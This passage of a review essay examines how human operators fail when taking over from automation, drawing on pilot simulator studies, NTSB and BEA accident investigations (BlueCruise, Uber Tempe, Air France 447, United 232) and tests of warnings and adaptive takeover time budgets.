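Chen and colleagues tried to separate startle from surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft through eight scenarios, including an engine failure, cargo breaking loose, a lightning strike and two uneventful flights. The pilots also heard a digit every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower clicking meant they had less attention to spare. After each scenario, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been on scales from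 1 to 5.

Pilots clicked 0.049 seconds later for each extra point of startle, while surprise had no separate effect. The whole range of the startle scale would therefore account for about 0.2 seconds, roughly the size of a laboratory switch cost. Having to control a damaged aircraft slowed them more. Compared with doing the clicking task on the runway, pilots were 0.46 seconds slower after the engine failure. They found the lightning the most startling event, but were only 0.12 seconds slower after it, which was no slower than in a normal take-off. The lightning required no action, and its effect passed within a few digits.

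The result for surprise is weak evidence, although it seems to contradict Landman and colleagues. The statistical model removed differences between scenarios, so it could detect an effect only if some pilots were more surprised than others by the same event. In most of the surprising scenarios, nearly all the pilots rated their surprise as high. The clicking task also measured spare attention rather than flying, and a pilot can click promptly while being wrong about what has failed.

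More experienced pilots slowed down less, with a correlation of −0.60 between flight hours and slowing. This figure covers all eight scenarios, including the two in which nothing went wrong, so it may show that experienced pilots needed less attention to fly the aircraft rather than that experience protects against startle.

Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, studied trainee pilots with about 240 flight hours each. In the first of two experiments, 27 trainees dealt with a stall and a 30-second failure of some instruments in a familiar single-engine simulator. Their total deviation from the assigned heading, altitude and speed, as a proportion of the assigned values, averaged 0.073 with the stall and 0.064 with the instrument failure. In the second experiment, 25 trainees flew a less familiar twin-engine aircraft, and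 an engine failure had a much larger effect than a minor fault.

Peng and colleagues conclude that urgent events impair performance and that familiarity reduces the effect. But a tailwind that causes a stall changes the aircraft's speed whatever the pilot does, so the score partly measures the event. The second experiment also changed both the aircraft and the emergency. Peng and colleagues cite two earlier studies that directly compared expected and unexpected events. In one, pilots who did not expect an engine failure landed successfully less often. The other found no significant difference.

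### Flying skill and thinking skill

Pilots can go through long stretches of a modern flight without steering or navigating, and Bainbridge predicted that their physical skills would decay as a result. An older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) suggests that other skills decay first. They trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still scanned the instruments and handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

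In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. They used a NASA simulator to test 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed which control movements to make, and then by hand without it. Only two said they ever practised flying by hand without the display.

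The pilots mostly flew well by hand. On the final approach, they missed very few targets for course, speed or altitude. They did worse in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them, pilots had to use radio beacons and paper charts. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. Seven then misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles. Six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the published minimum height. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors the researchers recorded. The typical mistake was failing to check the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what came next.

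Casner and colleagues also switched off the warnings that identify faulty instruments and introduced three faults. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they did not always diagnose the fault. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots commented on it, but only 11 compared it with the others. Twelve followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. The third fault made every airspeed reading wrong, the kind of failure that preceded the crash of Air France 447. All but one pilot flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and eight triggered it between 4 and 13 times.

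These pilots handled the controls smoothly but lost track of where they were and what had failed, so in a sudden takeover, faded skill should show up more in people's thinking than in their handling of the controls. From outside, this looks the same as the loss of situation awareness that follows inattention, but the remedies differ. A better display would help someone who has missed the last ten minutes, though it might do little for someone who is out of practice at diagnosing a fault from raw readings.

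Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. The pilots may always have found navigating by beacon and diagnosing a false airspeed harder than holding a heading. Mengelkoch's experiment compared performance before and after a break from flying, which makes skill loss the more plausible explanation, but it studied people who had stopped flying altogether.

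### What pilots think about

During the same flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those who reported more stray thoughts made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills by following what the automation does, and lose them if they let their minds drift. With only 16 pilots, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who were inattentive that day would also have had more stray thoughts and made more errors, even if they had lost no skill.

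Automation seems to encourage mind-wandering mainly by leaving people with nothing to do. In Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), 18 pilots flew an arrival into New York and chose how much to automate. They reported stray thoughts about equally often at both levels of automation. They reported them in 1 of 43 answers when they were entering something into the automation, compared with 25 of 101 when their hands were idle. These figures are probably low, because the flight was short and demanding and the pilots knew that the researchers were evaluating them.

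A pilot's assigned responsibility also affects how often their mind wanders. In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors and calls out as the aircraft approaches each assigned altitude. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) had the 16 pilots from the skills experiment take both roles. Although the two jobs look almost identical when automation does most of the work, the pilots reported stray thoughts in 21% of their answers when assigned to fly and 41% when assigned to monitor.

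The monitoring pilots missed 35 of 142 altitude calls, about a quarter. They missed calls as often at the beginning of a flight segment as at the end, and their minds wandered from the start. This doesn't fit the vigilance decrement, although segments of about 16 minutes are short for testing it. Other duties had a larger effect than time spent monitoring. Pilots made 82% of calls when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were talking or handling equipment when a call was due.

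Whether daydreaming pilots missed more calls depended on the phase of flight. During the arrival, when one altitude followed another without a break, pilots who reported a stray thought just after a call was due had made 68% of those calls, compared with 91% for those whose minds were on the flight. On the approach, which had natural gaps, the daydreaming pilots had made 92% of the calls and the others 70%. Casner and Schooler think that pilots saved most of their daydreaming for the gaps. Automation can fail at any time, however, so a pilot who manages her attention well in routine flight could still be daydreaming when it does.

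### Waking up and taking over

Some operators may be asleep when they must take over. An operator woken by an alarm has not been following the situation, and her workload suddenly goes from nothing to a great deal. She also has sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking. In *Effects of sleep restriction, sleep inertia, and overload on complex cognitive performance*, Wickens, Laux and colleagues (2014) pooled earlier findings on sleep and complex thinking, and separately modelled how people manage too many tasks after a sudden failure. They noted a lack of research on the two together. Adding the separate effects would be a guess, because a groggy operator may choose badly which tasks to drop.

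*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* reports a 2025 experiment that combined sleep with a takeover, though for drivers rather than pilots. Once the automation was driving, the seat reclined to 45 degrees and a voice told people whether they were allowed to sleep. To return control, the simulator raised the seat, sounded a tone and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds, more than four times the warning usually given in driving experiments. If nobody took over by then, the car stopped. Because researchers cannot make people fall asleep on command, those who sleep may differ from those who stay awake in other ways, such as how tired they were when they arrived.

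On many ships, the engineer on duty may already rest in a cabin until an alarm sounds, and the captain may be anywhere on board when a junior officer calls for help. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) used such calls as a stand-in for an autonomous ship's request for a human to take over. The study used an online questionnaire rather than a simulator. Its respondents were 47 master mariners, people qualified to command merchant ships, and 38 of them had been called to the bridge in an emergency.

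A captain called to the bridge has to get there, find out why the officer called, judge how urgent the problem is and take command. The respondents estimated they needed an average of 2.9 minutes before they were ready to make decisions in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimate for an emergency was ten minutes. For the most stressful call they could remember, they reported needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available.

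Three minutes is a little under 40% of the captain's available time, about the same share as Gold's drivers took to make their first input when they had seven seconds. But the captain still has five minutes, enough to check her first impression and change her mind, while the driver has about four seconds. The three minutes also include the walk to the bridge, so they are not comparable with a takeover time.

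The correlation between experience and the estimates was almost exactly zero. The source of the information seemed to matter. Of 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 found the junior officer's handover effective, and 18 found the bridge alarms effective. An autonomous ship with no officer on the bridge would have only the alarms. All these figures rely on captains' memories, sometimes of frightening events years earlier, and exclude captains who could no longer fill in a questionnaire.

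*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and finds that unsafe control actions by people who supervise ships from shore cluster in handovers and emergencies. "Unsafe control action" is a term from hazard analysis, in which engineers trace what could go wrong in a design, so the clustering is mainly evidence of where analysts expect errors and much weaker evidence of how often operators make them.

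### Small samples of people who know they are being tested

Twenty pilots are enough to show a large effect if each one does the task both ways. In Landman's experiment, 16 pilots lowered the nose first when they expected the stall, but only 6 did so when it was unexpected. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. The pilots' experience did not remove the effect of surprise in those conditions.

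Small studies provide only weak evidence that two groups do not differ. Casner and colleagues report that pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at work handled the faults no better than the others. But they compared seven pilots with nine, and groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 air traffic control experiment, had 102 students in each of two groups, enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Students are far easier to recruit than captains, so researchers usually have to choose between a large sample and an expert one. Jamieson and Skraaning faced the same problem with the nuclear crews in their simulator study.

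Small samples are least informative about disasters. All 20 of Landman's pilots recovered from the surprise stall. If each pilot had a probability p of failing, the chance that all 20 would recover is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. The results are therefore compatible with a failure rate anywhere from near zero to about one in seven. Airlines have about 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, according to Peng and colleagues, a risk too small for any simulator study to measure directly.

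Pilots probably perform better when they know they are being tested than they would on an ordinary night flight. They pay more attention under observation, expect something to go wrong and face no danger. Landman's deception produced surprise ratings of 8.4 out of 10 but startle ratings of only 4.3, and the pilots were no more anxious than when they expected the stall. Other features of these experiments make pilots perform worse. Casner's pilots had a co-pilot who was told not to volunteer help and a cockpit with its fault warnings switched off, and Chen's pilots flew a light aircraft that few of them used at work. Nobody has measured these opposing biases, so the error rates in these studies should not be treated as rates for real flights.

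## Accident investigations

Accident reports avoid the main weaknesses of simulator studies because the people involved faced real danger and did not know it was coming. Recorders in modern cars and aircraft also log events to a fraction of a second, so investigators can often tell which of the five steps failed: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or regaining stable control.

### Two drivers who never took over

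Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed on certain motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and step in when the automation misses something, because the car issues no takeover request for a hazard it hasn't detected. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the car alerts the driver to look ahead after five continuous seconds of looking away.

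On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise at 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane and killed its driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Ford using BlueCruise hit a stopped Hyundai in Philadelphia and pushed it into the Toyota stopped in front. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the two crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact.

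The gaze camera shows where the San Antonio driver was looking.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 | Alert to look at the road |
| 8 | Another alert to look at the road |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Looks at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Looks at the road |

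The driver was following directions to a charging station and looked at the road for a total of one second in the five seconds before the crash. (Another passage of the report gives a total of 0.4 seconds, which matches only his longest single glance.) The last alert came eight seconds before impact, which is longer than the seven-second time budget in most driving experiments. But the alert was about where he was looking, not about the Honda, and three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. Any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more reset the alert timer, so the monitoring software classed him as attentive until he crashed.

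In Philadelphia, the camera software recorded the driver looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. A photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car and found that the software classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. They estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the state's legal limit of 0.08. She may never have looked at the road, or may have looked without understanding what she saw.

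The San Antonio driver did not notice the hazard, and the Philadelphia driver either did not notice it or did not understand it. Neither began to move from passive monitoring to active control, so a jump in effort during that transition cannot have caused their failure. The time needed to mentally reset after each shift of attention could have contributed slightly in San Antonio, where the driver moved his eyes between screen and road five times in five seconds. If each reset took 200 milliseconds, it would have used up half of a 0.4-second glance. But someone steering by hand while reading a map would lose time in the same way.

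A better alarm would have been hard to provide because the cars also had trouble detecting the hazard. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because signs and bridges could otherwise trigger sudden braking. Emergency braking required a detection confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stopped Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0.

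Other drivers met the same hazards moments earlier. In San Antonio, a woman who was controlling her own speed changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda. In Philadelphia, a driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. She had noticed and acted in time but failed at the last step, which was to regain stable control. The NTSB mentions no automation in her car, so people can evidently overcorrect after an emergency swerve without a handover from automation.

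### Looking up one second before impact

In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving equipment killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The test operator in the driver's seat was paid to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber required her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video from inside it.

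| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar first detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Software alternates between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classes her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
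| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause before braking, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and gradual slowing begins | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the pause before emergency braking because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent braking, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

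Once the operator looked up, she responded in about a second, roughly as fast as Google's test drivers and in less than half the time Gold's drivers took with five seconds' warning. She noticed the danger too late, but there is no sign that switching to active control delayed her further.

Tempe police calculated that the car could have slowed at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At the recorded speeds, full braking would have had to begin about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop the car in time. If the operator needed a second to respond, she would have had to look up at least 2.1 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for about five seconds when she looked up, which is far longer than a switch cost of a fifth of a second. An alert at the start of the pause would have helped little, because it would have sounded only about 0.2 seconds before she looked up.

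### Air France 447

Air France 447 fits the popular claim more closely, because the pilots noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected and took control. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02, and two copilots remained. At 2:10:05, the speed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected.

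One copilot announced almost immediately that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet, losing speed. The other copilot was slow to notice the climb. He told his colleague to descend, but the correction was too small. The stall warning began about 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, by which time the aircraft had stalled. None of the three pilots worked out what was wrong, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. All 228 people on board died.

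The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, lists the crew's errors in order. The crew made inappropriate control inputs, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, noticed the change in flight path late, did not recognise the approaching stall, and then did not diagnose the stall itself. Most of these are failures of understanding, but the first came within seconds after the autopilot disconnected, which is when the popular claim predicts errors.

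The later errors fit the claim less well. If the switch to active control alone had caused them, the pilots should have recovered within a few seconds, or perhaps minutes, as they got used to flying by hand, but they were still holding the nose up long after that. The early mistakes complicate this argument, because the first climb turned a minor fault into a stall. A brief disruption could have started a sequence that was hard for the pilots to stop even after the disruption's direct effects had worn off.

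The task also required little effort at first. An aircraft in steady cruise will usually keep flying safely if the pilot holds the nose angle and engine thrust roughly where they were. The airspeed readings became valid again within about a minute. The crew's workload rose partly because they misunderstood the situation and then had to deal with the results, so the added workload was as much an effect of their errors as a cause.

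Surprise and lack of practice explain more. According to AVweb, neither copilot had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings. The pilots in Casner's study also had trouble with false airspeed readings, even though they knew they were being tested. The Air France copilots faced the same kind of fault without expecting it, in a flight-control mode with fewer automatic protections than usual. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computers to accept as valid and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

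The BEA also studied other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews kept control of their aircraft, even though they too had to switch suddenly from monitoring to handling a fault. The flights differed in weather, altitude and how long the readings were wrong, so they are not a proper control group, but they show that losing airspeed readings and having to take over was not enough on its own to cause a crash.

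### A crew that coped

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines 232 was cruising over Iowa with the autopilot on when a fan disc in its tail engine broke apart. The fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move any of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. They had no procedure for this because the designers had thought it practically impossible. The aircraft began to roll to the right. Captain Al Haynes reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings leveled.

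The crew then steered with the two remaining engines, using more thrust on one side to turn and changing the thrust on both to climb or descend. They flew like this for about 44 minutes and reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft broke up as it landed. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. In its 1990 accident report, the US safety board wrote that the crew's performance was "highly commendable and greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

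The effort required of this crew rose at least as suddenly as on Air France 447, and their job was far harder, but they did not fail. A large, sudden increase in effort is therefore not enough by itself to make skilled people fail. This crew had several advantages, most obviously time.

| Event | Time from the first sign of trouble to impact |
|---|---|
| Tempe | 5.6 seconds from the car's first detection of the pedestrian |
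| San Antonio | About 12 seconds from the first clear line of sight |
| Air France 447 | 4 minutes 23 seconds from autopilot disconnection |
| United 232 | About 44 minutes from the engine failure |

The crew had 44 minutes, so they could try a change in thrust, see what the aircraft did and try again. They also had time to get help from Dennis Fitch, a training captain travelling as a passenger. He came to the cockpit about 15 minutes after the failure and took over the throttles so the others could do the rest of the work. United had trained its crews to share information and question one another, and Haynes later gave that training much of the credit.

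Time explains only part of the difference, since Haynes levelled the wings in the opening moments, when he had no more time than the Air France copilots. He also had clearer evidence, because a loud bang and controls that did nothing are hard to mistake for a minor problem, while the Air France crew had several instruments that contradicted each other. Haynes was in his seat, and the weather was good. These differences make a situation much easier to understand, and most of them have nothing to do with how much effort it requires.

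People cite United 232 as the model of a good response partly because it reached an airport, and luck helped it get there. The board had other DC-10 pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator and concluded that crews could not be trained to do it reliably. In 1985, Japan Air Lines 123 lost all its hydraulics and most of its tail fin. Its crew also used the engines to stay in the air, for about half an hour, but the plane crashed into a mountain and 520 people died.

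### What accident reports leave out

Investigators mostly study takeovers that failed, so their reports alone can't show whether suddenness makes accidents more likely. Suppose that operators take over suddenly 10,000 times a year and ten of these takeovers end in accidents. All ten reports would describe a quiet period, a sudden rise in effort and then an error, whether or not suddenness made a difference. To find out, researchers would also need to know how often gradual takeovers end in accidents. If ten out of 10,000 do, suddenness makes no difference, but if only one does, suddenness makes accidents ten times as likely.

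Successful takeovers rarely leave a record. The gaze-monitoring module in the BlueCruise cars saves data only after an airbag event, emergency braking by the car or sudden braking by the driver, so investigators get no data from it when a driver notices a stopped car early and changes lanes smoothly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test fleet in Tempe had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and that in one of them the operator took control and avoided a head-on collision. Few people heard of that takeover until investigators looked into the fatal crash.

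Even the count of crashes is unreliable. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. American carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had reported fewer than ten each. NTSB thinks the main reason is probably that Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so these figures can't be used to compare how well different carmakers' drivers take over.

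Hindsight is another problem, because investigators always know how the event ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how each event had ended. Those who were told the ending rated it as more likely than other readers did, and thought they would have seen it coming.

NTSB concluded that both BlueCruise drivers had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. In San Antonio the road was straight and lit for 1,300 feet before the Honda, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. But a driver who can see a car ahead does not necessarily know that it has stopped. At night in light traffic, the main clue is that its image grows, at a rate of about

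rate of growth = wv/D²

where w is the width of the car ahead, v is the closing speed and D is the distance. Researchers often assume that people notice the growth once it reaches about 0.003 radians per second. For a car 1.75 metres wide and a closing speed of 33.4 metres per second, that happens at about 140 metres, just over four seconds before impact. The Honda's hazard lights were probably flashing and could have given an earlier clue, although neither the Ford driver nor the woman who avoided the Honda remembered seeing them. An attentive driver probably had enough time to change lanes, as she did, but much less than 12 seconds.

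It is even less certain that the driver in Philadelphia had time to react. At the Ford's speed, the stopped Hyundai would have been visible for about five seconds on an empty road. But the car that swerved around it had been ahead of the Ford in the same lane and may have blocked the view. The NTSB could not tell when that car moved out of the way, because the Ford's recorder kept only the last two seconds. If it moved only shortly before those two seconds, even a sober driver watching the road might have had less time than the average takeover takes in a simulator.

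Expectation also affects what people see. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. Drivers on a nearly empty motorway at night have just as little reason to expect a stopped car.

Accidents also combine causes that an experimenter would separate. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, had apparently been using her phone and was travelling 27 mph over the speed limit. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary car had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there. NTSB attributed both Ford drivers' distraction to overreliance on automation, which is plausible because studies of ordinary driving find that people do other things more when partial automation is on. But people also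 look at navigation screens and phones when steering by hand, and no report can show what either driver would have done without BlueCruise.

### How investigators divide responsibility

NTSB ranks causes by naming a "probable cause" and listing contributing factors separately, though neither it nor BEA assigns legal blame. In all three of NTSB's car cases, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road or to respond. For Tempe, NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. BEA instead described the loss of Air France 447 as a succession of events, starting with the blocked probes and ending with the crew's failure to diagnose the stall.

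Uber's decisions made the operator's failure more likely and more dangerous. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely checked the camera recordings of operators, and it had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving. Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB chairman, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

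In 2026, NTSB listed the driver first among the causes of the BlueCruise crashes but addressed all six of its new recommendations to others: three to the federal road safety regulator, two to Ford and one to the Department of Transportation. It asked for cars with partial automation to record what the system was doing and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. It asked Ford to make emergency braking compulsory while BlueCruise is on and to limit how far the car can exceed the speed limit. At the time of the crashes, drivers could turn emergency braking off. Even with the cruise control that reads speed limits, they could set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. When NTSB (2026) announced the findings, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, also called on manufacturers and regulators to act.

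The recommendations on monitoring drivers apply most directly to these two crashes. NTSB wants cameras that add up repeated short glances away from the road and can distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in front of it. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, already tests for both. To meet its standard, a car must warn a driver who has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. He might still have avoided that warning if he had looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, but nobody can now check whether he did.

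The six recommendations aim to keep the driver watching, to have the car brake if she isn't, to keep its speed down and to improve the evidence after a crash. None aims to make it easier to take control, which makes sense if drivers fail mostly at noticing. BEA's 41 recommendations after Air France 447 include changes to pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design, because that crew noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected but then misunderstood what was happening. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators had to face the separate question of whether designers should count on people to intervene correctly at all.

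## Tests of better warnings, handovers and practice

Designers who do rely on people to intervene have tried to make it easier by changing the warning, the display, the way control passes to the operator, and what she does while the automation is working. Each change addresses only some of the five explanations for takeover errors.

### Warnings that are easier to notice or come earlier

Operators should be less likely to miss a signal that reaches more than one sense. Liang and colleagues summarize an experiment by Yoon and others in which drivers were talking on the phone or watching a video when the car asked them to take over. The request came as an image, a sound, a vibration or some combination of these. Drivers took about 2.4 seconds on average with one kind of signal and 2.1 seconds with two, and a third made no further difference.

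A car at 120 km/h travels ten metres in those 0.3 seconds. But the standard deviation within each condition was about one second, so the differences between drivers were much larger than the difference between warnings. Most drivers evidently noticed a single signal quickly, which left little room for a better one to help.

A staged warning begins mildly and becomes more insistent if the operator does not respond. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, used one to tell students when to hand a task to the computer or take it back. They first heard a tone. If they ignored it and kept performing badly, further signals came as the display changed colour from white through blue, green and yellow to red. Montgomery did not compare this with a single tone, so the experiment cannot show whether the stages helped. An early,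 mild cue could get a driver to look at the road before she has to act, but she could also learn to wait for the last stage.

An earlier warning gives the operator more time, including time to look around, so it addresses two of the explanations at once. If the car cannot detect the problem sooner, it can still gain time by slowing down after the request, which Liang and colleagues include in their description of a takeover. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h and is seven seconds, or 233 metres, from an obstacle. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, the time t it takes to get there satisfies

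33.3t − t² = 233

which gives t ≈ 10 seconds. The driver gains three seconds, and the car's speed at the obstacle would be 48 km/h instead of 120. The cost is that traffic behind has to slow down too.

### Fitting the time budget to the driver

A fixed time budget is too short for some drivers and longer than others need. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive one. The car first predicts how long this driver will take, in this situation, to make her first deliberate input. It then adds a buffer, which gives her time for the manoeuvre itself and allows for errors in the prediction:

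time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Finally, the car issues the request when that much time is left before the automation reaches its limit. The table gives two invented examples at 120 km/h, with a six-second buffer.

| Driver | Predicted takeover time | Time budget | Distance from the limit when the request sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 2 s | 8 s | 267 m |
| Holding a magazine | 5 s | 11 s | 367 m |

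The prediction is slightly circular, because by McDonald and colleagues' estimate drivers take over 0.27 seconds later for each extra second of budget. Take a driver who needs 2.7 seconds when her budget is seven. Adding six seconds gives 8.7, but with that budget she would respond later and use up some of the buffer. If T is her takeover time and B the budget, the car has to solve two equations together:

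T = 2.7 + 0.27(B − 7)

B = T + 6

The budget is about 9.3 seconds and the takeover time is 3.3 seconds. The correction is only 0.6 seconds, so the circularity is not a serious obstacle.

Unusually slow drivers are a bigger problem. If 2% of drivers need more than seven seconds to take over, a budget of 9.3 seconds leaves them less than 2.3 seconds for the manoeuvre. An adaptive budget helps these drivers only if the car can identify them beforehand.

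Liang and colleagues tabulate the data a car could use for this. They class data on traffic and road conditions, the automation's own logs, and steering and pedal sensors as widely validated. They class cameras that track the driver's gaze as "emerging", but their text describes gaze as a consistently validated predictor that is ready for use. The more cautious rating seems right, because BlueCruise's camera software could not distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. A car that used such software to set an adaptive time budget would predict a quick takeover by a driver who was looking at a phone and needed extra time.

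The size of the buffer is also uncertain. The six-second average depends on the budgets that researchers recommended. Nine experiments in Liang and colleagues' table compared several budgets, and in six of them the researchers recommended the longest one they had tried, so the average partly reflects which budgets they chose to test. Li and others tested the buffer more directly by comparing three, four, five and six seconds, and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions below the rate they had set in advance.

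#### When a warning comes too early

Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and outcome as an inverted U. Outcomes are poor when the budget is shorter than the driver needs, improve as it grows, then gradually worsen after a peak. This description is a qualitative synthesis of other researchers' findings rather than a curve fitted to data, so designers cannot use it to determine how many seconds are too many.

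"Outcome" here covers comfort and efficiency as well as safety. Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high beyond the peak, and attribute most of the decline to inefficient handovers that drivers dislike. Experiments disagree about how much time is too much. Wan and Wu tried time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, while the older drivers in Yin and Pan's experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

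An early takeover request is dangerous mainly if the driver sees nothing wrong and ignores it. Whether she ignores it may depend as much on its content as on its timing. For example, a driver who reads that her lane closes in 800 metres has a reason to act before she can see the cones.

### Showing what the automation is doing

A display of the system's state and limits is meant to prevent the loss of situation awareness, but drivers may not realise they need one. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University experiment in which people covered about six kilometres in a simulator with and without automation. With automation, they rated their own awareness higher but travelled further before reacting both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a car with its indicator on, and to sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out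 from behind a sign.

The same research team reviewed earlier studies and concluded that continuous, easily understood feedback about the system's status and limits best supports takeovers. Such feedback makes sense for drivers who overestimate their awareness, because they are unlikely to look for the information themselves.

An experiment with 24 US Army aviators suggests that continuous feedback can backfire. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had them do four flight-like tasks at once. Software estimated the aviators' workload from the tasks in progress and shifted tasks between aviator and computer to keep that workload moderate. Some sessions had a display that explained the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and others had a display with less information.

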